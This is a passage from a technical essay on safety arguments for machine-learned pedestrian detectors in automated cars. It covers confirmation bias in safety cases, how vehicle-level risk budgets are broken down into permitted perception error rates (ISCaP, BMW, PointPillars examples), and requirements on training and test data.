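The 2017 paper does not show that its list of causes is complete, and it aims to cover only the "main causes". Burton's list in the University of York post a year later has four items and divides the subject differently. It has a separate entry for the lack of data for critical situations but none for a changed camera position. Lists like these come from experience, and people had not been working with learned perception for long.

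The distribution condition fails as well, because small risks add up. Let R be the highest acceptable rate of hazardous misperceptions, treating all of them as equally severe for simplicity, and let r₂ to r₆ be the rates that remain from the causes behind G2 to G6. If the list is complete, G1 follows when

r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅ + r₆ ≤ R

Suppose R is 10 per billion kilometres. Five causes may each look well controlled at a rate of 4, yet the total could be 20. "Robust" and "uniform" are not rates, so a deductive version of the argument has to replace each sub-claim with a numerical limit. It also needs side claims that the limits add up to no more than R and that no cause is missing.

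The causes also depend on one another. The sum is still valid, because it counts an error with two causes twice and so overestimates the total, but the dependence affects how engineers measure each rate. A team might test the original car in snow and the van with the higher camera in dry weather, and find few errors in either. The van could still miss many people in snow. Engineers therefore have to measure each rate with the other causes also present, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

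Doubts about the sub-claims accumulate in a similar way. When the sub-claims of a deductive step are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence in each. If a team is 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims and 80% confident that the list is complete, its confidence in G1 is 0.95⁵ × 0.80, or about 62%. If the sub-claims are dependent, the team can instead add up the doubts, five times 5% plus 20%, for a confidence of at least 55%. These figures are invented, and such calculations deserve caution because, as Bloomfield and Rushby report, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 earlier methods of calculating confidence in safety arguments and got implausible results from all of them. But the example shows why a team with good evidence for every sub-claim can still have a weak case for G1.

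Under Rushby's rule, the remaining uncertainty is in the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where *e* is the evidence and *c* the claim. The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence and negative for counterevidence. Take G3 and a good test result on images from the same cities as the training data. A robust network might achieve this with a probability of 0.95 and a fragile one with 0.90, which gives 0.05 / 1.85, or about 0.03. In cities that are new to the network, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.20, which gives 0.64. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgements to numbers here, but even a rough judgement would show that the first test says almost nothing about G3. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues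 (2019) later returned to the question of how much confidence such evidence deserves.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, think AI weakens the deductive foundation of safety arguments and pushes them towards induction and statistics. Two of their reasons are that evaluators often have no settled right answers to compare a system with, and that outside suppliers may change a model without notice. Both apply mainly to generative AI. A pedestrian detector has labelled test images, and the carmaker can freeze its weights. Another of their reasons, that nobody can trace a large network's behaviour to its parts, does apply to the detector, but it affects the evidence for the sub-claims more than the logic that connects them. A deductive argument is worth writing even if nobody can complete it, because it forces the team to state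 that its list of causes may have gaps.

### Arguing towards a chosen conclusion

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to release the system, and their task is to argue that it is safe. This invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports a belief and neglect information that contradicts it. The positive wording of G2 to G6 could make this bias worse. A team that needs to show robustness against distributional shift can choose which shifts to test, and will most easily think of those it has already prepared for.

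In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued against basing US regulation on safety cases. She summarised her reasons in a mailing-list thread headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014). She considered most of the published safety cases she had seen incorrect, and thought reviewers were as prone to confirmation bias as authors. She also argued that regulators can't be experts in every kind of argument a company might submit, and that there may be too few of them. By her figures, Norway had about 100 highly trained staff for 105 offshore oil installations, while two US agencies shared about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations.

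The standard example is the loss of Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod. In the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that was full of errors and missed the key dangers. According to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record is weak evidence by the measure above, since an aircraft with an undiscovered fire hazard could also fly for many years.

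According to the Haddon-Cave review, as quoted by Hawkins, a Nimrod safety case prepared with proper skill, care and attention would have saved the aircraft. The accident can therefore be read as evidence that safety cases matter, or that organisations under ordinary pressures will write bad ones. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, leans towards the second reading, citing research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases but accept that criticism as credible.

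Leveson prefers prescriptive rules based on historical precedent, and she points out that civil aviation, which has an excellent safety record, uses such rules instead of safety cases. The comparison is not strong evidence, and earlier in the same thread she called it "dicey" to link countries' accident rates to their ways of regulating. A more basic difficulty is that in 2017 learned perception had hardly any precedent from which to derive rules. Leveson and Thomas (2023), in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, agree with much of the Bosch diagnosis. They write that most software-related accidents happen when software does exactly what its requirements specify, and that more rigour in development won't fix bad requirements. But they think engineers must design safety in from the start, using better hazard analysis, and cannot add it afterwards by argument. They leave open how to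 assure an AI component that has to meet safety requirements.

### Independent review and defeaters

One reply to the objection is independent assessment. Rushby thinks the best protection against bias is vigorous examination by several reviewers with different points of view. Independent assessment can still fail, as it did in the Nimrod case, which had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Rushby worries most that a safety case written for one system will get far fewer reviews than a standard that a whole industry has examined, so he recommends that most safety cases adapt templates the community has already scrutinised. This is another reason to keep ISO 26262 for the parts of the car it suits. It would also help if other companies used and criticised the Bosch structure, because they might notice a missing cause.

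Another reply is to search for objections as part of writing the argument. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or its support. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as records from cars on the road that show a detector missing e-scooter riders. An undercutting defeater weakens the support without showing that the claim is false. For example, if all the test images for G3 came from the training cities, the network may still be robust, but the test doesn't show it.

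Bloomfield and Rushby made defeaters central to Assurance 2.0, their revised method for building safety cases. Developers must search for defeaters systematically and record how they dealt with each one, whether by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the system or the argument. A separate team can also write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe, which needs only one strong defeater to succeed. Some doubts will remain, and the developers must examine and consciously accept them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to the most capable general-purpose AI models, treats the top claim as unsupported until the developers have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

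Hawkins builds a similar search into each stage of writing, so that developers question every level of the argument before they add the next. His example is an insulin pump whose listed hazards are low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The developers look for challenges and recall that patients have had allergic reactions to the materials of earlier pumps, so they add this hazard and a claim about it. Adding one hazard doesn't show that the list is complete, so Hawkins also includes an argument about how carefully engineers compiled it and a system for users to report new hazards.

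The gap in S1 needs the same treatment. Developers can document how they looked for causes of error, and the carmaker can investigate every serious miss on the road for causes not on the list. Neither step would prove the list complete. The investigations would at least give the company a way to discover missing causes, although it might learn of some only through a crash.

Defeaters don't remove confirmation bias, because the team making the argument can choose weak ones. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make an argument look well tested without threatening it. It proposes a record for each defeater that includes the reason for raising or dismissing it, the assumptions behind that judgement, and how badly it could damage the argument. The reason matters most when a team dismisses a defeater, because a reviewer who reads it can check whether the dismissal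 was justified.

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, address completeness in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. They divide a vehicle's life into requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. They examine the steps within each phase under six headings from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. A team that used these headings would probably have thought of labelling errors, which involve people, methods and measurement. But headings this broad don't guarantee that anyone will think of the right cause. Chen and colleagues list the practical handling of defeaters and confirmation bias among the remaining weaknesses of Assurance 2.0.

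The timing of the argument also matters. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, find that many people in the car industry still see the argument as a way of wrapping up a finished project. Teams that gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have, a bias that Loba and colleagues connect with severe incidents in aviation. They want engineers to develop the car and the argument together from the concept phase, and to keep revising the argument after release. In the Bosch example, engineers would draft G1 to G6 before anyone recorded a training image. They would then see early that C1 still consists of four unknowns, and that they can't decide how much data or testing is enough until they have values for them.

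## From vehicle-level risk to permitted perception errors

The Bosch argument leaves four values open for its detector: the distance X1, the lateral accuracy X2, the false negative rate X3 and the false positive rate X4. To set them, engineers need a way to derive the permitted errors of one component from the risk of the whole car. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found in *The missing link* that earlier safety arguments lacked this step. One argument included two sample claims but did not connect them: that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and that the detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them.

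### Detection rates and crashes

Suppose a supplier reports that its network detects 95% of pedestrians. An engineer can't turn this into a crash rate without knowing where the other 5% were, how long the network missed them, how often the car meets people in its path, and what the rest of the car would have done.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring a detector by how much its errors would affect the driving. Their metric gives less weight to some detections, depending on factors such as the object's distance and speed. They generated scenes in which their metric and the standard ones disagreed, and people sided with theirs 79% of the time.

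The duration of an error matters too. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) bypassed the perception of the open-source driving software Apollo and fed it a list of objects from a simulator. In one scenario, the car approaches another vehicle and follows it to a red light, while that vehicle disappears from the list at random. They varied the share of time the vehicle was listed separately from the average length of the gaps, and ran every combination at least 30 times. The length of the gaps mattered much more than the share of time the vehicle was listed.

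However, *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that detectors' scores on standard metrics, which count matches between reported and real objects, correlated strongly with how well a car drove when it relied on those detectors. A metric based on the planner's behaviour correlated less strongly, at 0.78 with the driving score and 0.77 with the number of collisions. The experiments used a single planner, and the paper concedes that others might depend on different cues.

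An engineer choosing between two detectors may therefore do well to pick the one with the better standard score. But a correlation only helps to rank detectors. It doesn't show how often a car with the best one would crash, or whether that rate is acceptable. X3 and X4 are meant to establish both.

### Contracts and partial specifications

In the contract that Burton and his colleagues proposed for the detector, the template with X1 to X4 is the guarantee. One of the assumptions might be that the car can stop in time when the detector finds a person only 10 metres ahead. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², this assumption holds up to about 32 km/h. Above that speed, the car could hit someone even if the detector met its guarantee. Another assumption might be that other parts of the car, such as radar, detect enough of the people the detector misses. A more reliable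 radar would allow a higher X3.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians, contains a requirement of this kind. The learned component has to identify a pedestrian whenever the radar reports a time to collision of less than 4 seconds. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing in on it. For a pedestrian who is standing still, X1 is therefore about 33 metres at 30 km/h and 56 metres at 50 km/h. The developers checked the 4 seconds against braking distances at different speeds. To prevent needless braking, the component must also reject false alarms that do not resemble its training data.

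Such requirements form a partial specification, which only rules out some outputs in some situations. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) divides it into two parts. The first lists what the car must perceive, such as a pedestrian's position, size, movement and activity. It also lists conditions that affect how hard this is, such as lighting, clothing and how much of the person is hidden. The second sets the detection range, permitted uncertainty and timing for each driving situation, so that the risk of a crash stays reasonable.

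Testers still need labelled images to check whether a network meets X3. Some partial specifications can be checked without labels. For example, engineers could require that a mirrored image produce mirrored boxes. But a network that misses everyone in a wheelchair in both images would pass this check. Properties like this can expose faults, but they can't replace a permitted miss rate.

### Where the acceptable risk comes from

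ISO 21448 requires developers to set an acceptance criterion for the risk that remains, and leaves the value to them. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe the main principles it offers for choosing one:

- ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"): developers reduce the risk until further reductions would take unreasonable effort.
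- Minimum endogenous mortality: the system may add only a small fraction to the lowest death rate found in any age group.
- GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"): the system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.
- Positive risk balance: the system must prevent more harm than it causes.

All of these need a benchmark to compare the risk with. In ISO 21448's example, the hazard is that an emergency brake activates for no reason and the car behind runs into the braking car. The benchmark is the average distance people drive between rear-end collisions, calculated by dividing the total distance driven in a year by the number of such collisions. Betschinske and colleagues point out that this comparison is cautious because most needless braking doesn't cause a collision, but lenient because an emergency brake can't prevent every rear-end collision and so may do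 less good than the comparison implies.

The same division gives a figure for human drivers in general. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) count 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries over the 252.8 billion kilometres people drove on German motorways in 2019. That is one accident per 12.7 million kilometres, or one per about 130,000 hours at an average of 100 km/h. The authors, who worked at Intel and Mobileye, think an automated car should be 10 to 100 times better than a human driver, which they round to one severe accident in 1 million to 10 million hours.

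BMW used a positive risk balance for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3 the driver may look away from the road but must take over when asked. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes BMW's method, compares the car with human drivers separately for light, severe and fatal injuries, and adds a safety factor. In its example, people suffer 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of manual driving. The automated car must therefore cause fewer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour, and fewer still once the safety factor is applied. Crashes that other road users cause and the car can't prevent do not count.

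Positive risk balance sets a limit that depends heavily on which human driving the system is compared with. Few people die in traffic jams, so a system that drives only in them has to meet a stricter limit than one for country roads. The criterion is also an average, so a car could meet it while exposing wheelchair users to more danger than human drivers do, provided it protected everyone else better.

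ISO 26262 contains no explicit limit, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* reconstructs a limit of the order of 10⁻⁸ per hour from the standard's tables. Minimum endogenous mortality gives a similar figure. If the lowest natural death rate is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year and a car may add a twentieth of that, the limit is 10⁻⁵ per year, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for someone who drives 400 hours a year. The limit implicit in ISO 26262 is the same for every road and applies to each hazard separately, however many there are. A positive risk balance instead constrains the sum over all hazards, so engineers have to divide one total among them.

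### The ISCaP template

Salay and colleagues, from the University of Waterloo and the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO, designed the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), a template for dividing up that total. SAE International published a version in 2022. ISCaP follows Rushby's rule that every step above the evidence should be deductive. Its claims are upper bounds on probabilities, and a formula connects each bound to the ones below it.

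ISCaP treats driving as a sequence of states, one snapshot of the car and its surroundings for each frame the perception component processes. The top claim is that the probability of a randomly chosen state being a crash caused by misperception is no higher than a given bound. It assumes that the rest of the car works as designed.

The first step divides these crashes among hazardous misperception patterns. A pattern pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of errors that would make the car do something dangerous in it. For example, when the car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, the dangerous sequences are those in which it fails to see an oncoming vehicle for long enough, or misjudges the vehicle's position or speed by enough, to start turning too soon. If two patterns overlap, engineers create a third for the overlap so no crash counts twice. One further bound covers the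 crashes that fit no pattern.

The second step splits each pattern's probability into three factors. Exposure is the probability that a state ends the scenario in question. The misperception rate is the probability that a dangerous sequence of errors occurs, given the scenario. The crash rate is the probability of a crash, given both. The bound on the top claim is then

γ = r + Σ cᵢ · mᵢ · eᵢ

where *r* covers the crashes outside all patterns, and *c*, *m* and *e* are the bounds on crash rate, misperception rate and exposure for pattern *i*. The engineers must also show that each pattern includes every sequence of errors that could cause a crash in its scenario. They can look for missing ones with fault analysis, or simulate the scenario many times and check that every crash contains a listed sequence.

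In the third step, engineers break down the misperception rate by conditions that make perception harder without changing how the car drives, such as rain, darkness or an unusual vehicle colour. They multiply the rate under each condition by the condition's frequency, then add the results. Some of the frequencies can come from weather bureaus and vehicle sales figures.

The last step goes from sequences of errors to errors in single frames, because a detector's test results are reported per frame. A linking expression, which can differ between conditions, gives the probability of a dangerous sequence in terms of the error rate per frame. Salay and colleagues suggest that errors caused by rain may be independent from one frame to the next, whereas a car with a poorly reflecting surface will keep causing them.

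The resulting metric counts only errors that could be dangerous in the scenario. (The paper's printed formula has "not in" where it should have "in", and would count the harmless outputs instead.) Failing to detect a parked car behind the vehicle lowers ordinary recall but does not affect the metric for a scenario with a car ahead. When a team retrains the network, only the error rates per frame need new tests, because the scenarios and exposures normally stay the same. This partly answers the earlier complaint that retraining makes old safety assessments hard to reuse.

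Unlike the Bosch structure, ISCaP uses limits that engineers can add up instead of words like "robust". It also includes incompleteness in the sum, as *r*, although finding a value for *r* is difficult. Salay and colleagues mention an American classification of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and suggest that the other 0.6% could be a basis for *r*. As they state, this assumes that automated cars crash in the same kinds of situation as human drivers. The assumption is doubtful because automated cars can make mistakes that no human driver makes. The Tempe software, for example, discarded a pedestrian's history whenever her label changed.

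### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues tried out the template with PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data, and KITTI, a public collection of recordings made in Karlsruhe, Germany, in clear summer daylight. They worked out one pattern, in which the car approaches a stopped vehicle and has to brake.

The car drives at up to 11.11 m/s (40 km/h). It brakes comfortably at 2.01 m/s² and in an emergency at 2.86 m/s², and should come to rest 4 metres behind the stopped vehicle. To brake comfortably from full speed, it has to start about 35 metres away and takes 5.5 seconds to stop. The detector processes 10 frames per second, so it has 55 chances to detect the vehicle in that time.

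If the detector loses the vehicle, the car may stop braking and speed up again. Salay and colleagues used a physical model and simulation to find that interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds (5 frames) at the worst moment is enough to make a crash unavoidable, even if the car then brakes as hard as it can. But a tracker between the detector and the planner drops a vehicle only after 9 missed frames in a row, so the detector has to miss the vehicle in at least 5 + 9 = 14 frames for a crash to become unavoidable.

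These 14 frames depend on the brakes as well as the detector. If the car could brake at 7 m/s² in an emergency, which was the limit for Uber's test vehicle, the same physical model would allow an interruption of about 0.89 seconds, and the dangerous number of misses would rise from 14 to 18. That figure is not in the paper, but it shows why nobody can set X3 for a detector without knowing which car it will go into.

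Not every set of 14 misses is dangerous, because the tracker bridges short gaps. Salay and colleagues nevertheless counted any 14 misses among the 55 frames, consecutive or not, and assumed that they always lead to a crash. This sets the crash rate to 1. If each frame has the same probability *p* of a miss and the misses are independent, the chance of at least 14 is

Σ C(55, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(55 − k), for k from 14 to 55

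where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* frames out of 55. (In the general expression that precedes this bound, the paper's sum starts at 1, which is another misprint.)

To estimate *p*, they tested PointPillars on frames with a car ahead. They treated crowded scenes, with more than 10 objects within 40 metres, as a separate condition because they expected more misses there. They then added a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence.

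| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Share of frames with a miss | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on that share | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on how common such scenes are | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the misperception rate | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

Adding the contributions gives a bound of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ on the misperception rate. For exposure, Salay and colleagues assumed a stopped vehicle at every intersection and 500 metres between intersections. The car covers 1.11 metres per state, so the exposure is 1.11 / 500, or 0.0022. The bound for the whole pattern is

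1 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0022 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per state

Almost 90% of this comes from crowded scenes, although the detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in them. The crowded sample is so small, with three misses in 67 frames, that the upper bound is more than twice the observed rate, and the sum magnifies the difference. If the team had tested as many crowded frames as ordinary ones and found the same miss rate, the total would have been nearly nine times lower. A developer who read only the final figure might try to improve the network for crowded streets, when the cheaper remedy is to collect more data there.

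### From states to driving hours

The probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ is for a single state, which lasts a tenth of a second. The paper doesn't convert this bound to an hourly rate, but an hour of driving has 36,000 states, so the bound is about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one crash every 126 hours. At 40 km/h, that is one crash every 5,000 kilometres from a single pattern in good weather.

The German motorway figure was one severe accident in 130,000 hours. The comparison is rough, because the roads differ and many collisions at city speeds injure nobody, but these differences are too small to offset a gap of about a thousandfold, so the bound is far too loose to justify releasing the car.

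The 126-hour figure rests on the cautious assumptions that a stopped vehicle waits at every intersection and that every set of 14 misses is harmful, so the car would not necessarily crash that often. A team could replace these assumptions with measurements, starting with the ones that add most to the total. Salay and colleagues meant the example as a demonstration and gave *r* no value, so they did not claim that the car was safe enough.

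### When one miss leads to the next

Assuming that misses are independent, by contrast, can make the bound too low. Suppose the detector always misses any vehicle it misses once, perhaps because the vehicle has an unusual shape. The chance of at least 14 misses then equals the chance of one, which is 0.973 × 0.067 + 0.043 × 0.110, or about 0.07. This calculation, which is also not in the paper, raises the bound about 700-fold, to more than five crashes an hour, from the same test results.

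Real detectors lie between these extremes, and they don't have to be near the worse one for the result to fail. If one stopped vehicle in 10,000 is never detected, because it is a low trailer or carries an odd load, that alone uses up the whole bound of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵. A test on about 1,500 frames would probably not contain such a vehicle.

Counting any 14 misses, instead of 14 in a row, does not leave enough margin to cover misses that share a cause. If misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be about one in 700 billion, even at the higher miss rate for crowded scenes. If such runs happen on the road, they will nearly always have a common cause, such as an unusual vehicle or low sun. The independent model leaves out these runs, which are the main way the detector could cause this crash.

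Salay and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their conclusions. They consider independence appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, where a detector that misses the car in one frame will probably miss it in all later frames too. They propose separate linking expressions for the two groups. The template allows this, but it is difficult to gather evidence of how common unusual cars are and which cars are unusual for the detector.

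Oboril and colleagues have a simpler model that avoids the linking expression but also has trouble with duration. They multiply the rate of severe perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error would cause a crash. They estimated that probability from 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. A situation counted as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the car was closing in on it with less than 5 seconds to a collision. Across all speeds, this was true about 20% of the time. To have at most one severe crash per million hours, the car could therefore make at most 5 severe perception errors in that time.

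They also tried the calculation in the other direction, with PointPillars and a different public data set. In 1.4 hours of recordings they found three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. Counting each frame as a separate error gave a crash about every 0.4 hours, while counting each miss as one error would have given one every 2.3 hours. Oboril and colleagues stress that PointPillars is an academic detector that uses only lidar, and that a real car would combine several sensors. They also point out that counting frames treats one miss of 500 frames the same as 100 misses of 5 frames.

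Both papers used PointPillars, but the calculated crash rate was one every 126 hours in the first and one every 25 minutes in the second. The data and roads differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. But much of the gap comes from the first model's tracker, which compensates for short misses. The second model has no such tracker. Because the length of a miss matters, a requirement for X3 should limit how long a miss may last and how often misses of that length may occur, as well as the percentage of frames.

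### Risk budgets in a production car

BMW's engineers derived permitted failures from a limit on injuries in a similar way. For short-lived scenarios, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* multiplies four quantities: how often the scenario occurs per hour, the probability that the car reacts wrongly, the probability that this leads to a collision, and the probability that the collision causes an injury of a given severity. The engineers set a limit on the product and solve for the probability that the car reacts wrongly. The paper's numbers are illustrative and don't come from BMW's own data.

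Sometimes the car doesn't need to react to a hazard. In a traffic jam, a tree falls between the car and the vehicle in front about 6 times in a billion hours. Even if the car never brakes and one such collision in ten causes a severe injury, the rate of severe injuries is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which the engineers can accept as part of the total. In other cases, the permitted failure rate is so low that no available sensor could achieve it. The paper gives automatic lane changing as an example and recommends leaving the feature out.

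A third scenario produces a requirement for perception. The vehicle ahead steers around another one that has stopped partly in the lane, and the automated car suddenly has to deal with it. This happens once in 50 hours. Without a reaction there is always a collision, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the engineers allow 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour for this scenario, the permitted probability of failure is

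10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The car may fail at most once in 2 million encounters. If the missing 5% are whole encounters, a detection rate of 95% means one failure in 20 encounters, which is 100,000 times the permitted rate. Demonstrating the required rate directly would take about 2 million encounters without a failure, which is not feasible on the road or on a test track.

The paper's solution is to divide the task among camera, radar and lidar, and to brake when at least two of them detect the obstacle. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians the three sensors fail 0, 1 and 2 times. The paper estimates their failure probabilities at about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000, since even a sensor that has never failed might fail next time. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail in the same encounter is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Showing this by testing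 only the finished car would take about 100 times as many encounters.

The weak point is again the assumption that sensors fail independently, and here the paper makes it the main subject of the analysis. Radar and lidar, for instance, can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background. The engineers therefore use a Bayesian network to model which conditions affect several sensors at once. This is a diagram of variables in which each variable's probability distribution depends on the variables leading to it. They draw many thousands of random cases from the network and calculate how often someone is hurt. This takes more work than multiplying three failure rates, but it can include the shared causes of failure that multiplication leaves out, provided someone has identified and measured them.

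In the illustration, 100,000 simulated cases of the partly blocked lane gave a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or worse injuries per hour, about seven times the limit for all scenarios together. The main cause was the car's speed, because at higher speeds the sensors detected the obstacle later and the car needed more room to stop. Making the sensors respond faster would have caused too much false braking. In the fleet data, the obstacle was usually a car trying to leave a congested neighbouring lane. The engineers therefore limited how much faster the automated car may drive than the traffic beside it. With this limit, the same perception errors did less harm, and the risk came within the budget.

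### Who does the breakdown

For ordinary driver assistance, engineers can often skip such calculations. They can limit how hard a lane-keeping system may steer, so the driver can correct its mistakes. One failure per 1,000 hours may then be acceptable, and a team can demonstrate that rate in road tests. From Level 3 upwards, the driver is no longer available at short notice, so the required failure rates become too low to test directly.

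ISO 21448 suggests that developers of these higher levels break the vehicle's acceptance criterion down into performance targets for components, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objects that the standard is vague about how to do it. The paper also objects to ISO/PAS 8800, the newer document on AI in road vehicles, because it assumes that developers have already done the breakdown under the two older standards and have assigned error rates to the AI component. The paper argues that developers of Level 3 systems have no adequate guidance for doing so.

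The objection is fair, though it is partly about the division of labour. A document on AI components can reasonably leave the whole car's risk budget out of scope, as the Bosch paper did. Methods for breaking down that budget also exist, as ISCaP and BMW's framework show. But if every document leaves the task to another, a team could choose X3 because its network happens to achieve it, do all the prescribed data and testing work, and produce careful evidence for a number that has no connection with crashes.

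Even a team that does the breakdown properly needs figures from outside the network. BMW's method uses data from customers' cars to estimate how often a scenario occurs. A company without a fleet has to borrow or guess these figures. If a partly blocked lane occurred once in 5 hours instead of once in 50, the car would be allowed to fail only once in 20 million encounters.

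## Whether the data represent the road

A permitted miss rate such as X3 applies to people on the road, but engineers can only measure a detector's miss rate on data. A detector could meet the limit on 100,000 test images and exceed it on the first rainy night of service if none of the images showed rain at night. The safety argument therefore needs evidence that the data represent the conditions in which the car will drive.

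Training data also partly stand in for the missing specification of what counts as a pedestrian. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the data as encoding the requirements that the model will embody. It notes that developers like not having to spell out requirements, but that this makes it hard to show that a system controls the risk of rare events such as accidents. If labellers are told to skip people sitting on the ground, that omission becomes part of the specification, even though no requirements document mentions it.

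Test data, unlike training data, are meant to reveal what the network failed to learn. They can't do this if they have the same gaps as the training data, so a good result in the training cities is weak evidence of robustness to distributional shift. Testing on a random split of the recorded frames gives even weaker evidence, because many test frames are then nearly identical to a training frame recorded a thirtieth of a second earlier. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask for a separate verification set that the developers never see, collected by people who are trying to make the model fail.

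### Four demands on the data

In 2019 Rob Ashmore, Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson proposed that data for safety-related learning should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi turned these four properties into requirements for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Gauerhof later reprinted the paper in a doctoral thesis, *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*.

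Gauerhof and colleagues start from the requirement that the car as a whole must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The operational design domain (ODD) is UK roads in daylight and variable weather, and they assume that people cross only at the crossing. From 50 metres away, the detector must find everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it. It may miss a person in no more than one frame in five, and it must place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position. They then derive 14 requirements for the data.

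Relevant data match the intended use. The images must show a road from a vehicle, with crossings and pedestrians of the kinds found in the UK, and must come from a camera similar to the car's and mounted in a similar place. Images of rain at night are irrelevant to this car because its ODD excludes darkness. A car that drives at night needs them, and dry night scenes are a poor replacement because headlights reflect off a wet road. Data can be relevant without being varied, since a thousand pictures of the same man on the same crossing could all be relevant.

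To be complete, the data must include a range of weather, pedestrians, distances and degrees of occlusion (how much of a person is hidden), as well as the effects of faults such as a scratched lens. The pedestrians should include wheelchair users and people in rare postures, such as someone crouching to pick up a dropped bag. But all five completeness requirements specify a "sufficient" range without defining it, so a team with three pictures of wheelchair users could claim to comply.

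For accuracy, labellers must mark every pedestrian with a box that contains the whole person and is at most 10% too large in either dimension. Even within this tolerance, a perfect detection can have an intersection over union of only 0.83, for example when a person fills a box of 40 by 100 pixels and the label measures 44 by 110. Missing labels are worse, because the network learns to ignore people and the evaluator counts correct detections as false positives. To show how much labels matter, Hawkins and colleagues cite a model that reads eye scans, which made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled each label by discussion instead of by majority vote.

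Balance means that no relevant group is under-represented. Gauerhof and colleagues ask for comparable numbers in each group, which suits training but can distort an estimate of risk. Suppose a detector finds 99% of people on foot and 80% of wheelchair users. Its recall is 89.5% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but almost 99% on a road where two pedestrians in 1,000 use a wheelchair. The balanced set exposes the detector's weakness with wheelchair users, but to estimate a crash rate, engineers have to weight each group by how often the car will meet it.

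Any mistake in the figures for the whole car also carries over into the data requirements. The 50-metre distance is based on the car slowing by about 20 km/h per second, or 5.6 m/s², which Gauerhof and colleagues call comfortable. The PointPillars example took 2.01 m/s² as comfortable braking. At that rate, stopping from 60 km/h takes 69 metres, so the data would have to include pedestrians who are farther away and appear smaller. Salay and colleagues found the crossing example compelling as an illustration but noted that it offers no general way to derive requirements on a component from requirements on the car.

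### Too many combinations

Completeness is out of reach once conditions combine. Take eight of them (light, weather, road surface, distance, clothing, posture, occlusion and background) and give each only five values. The number of combinations is

5⁸ = 390,625
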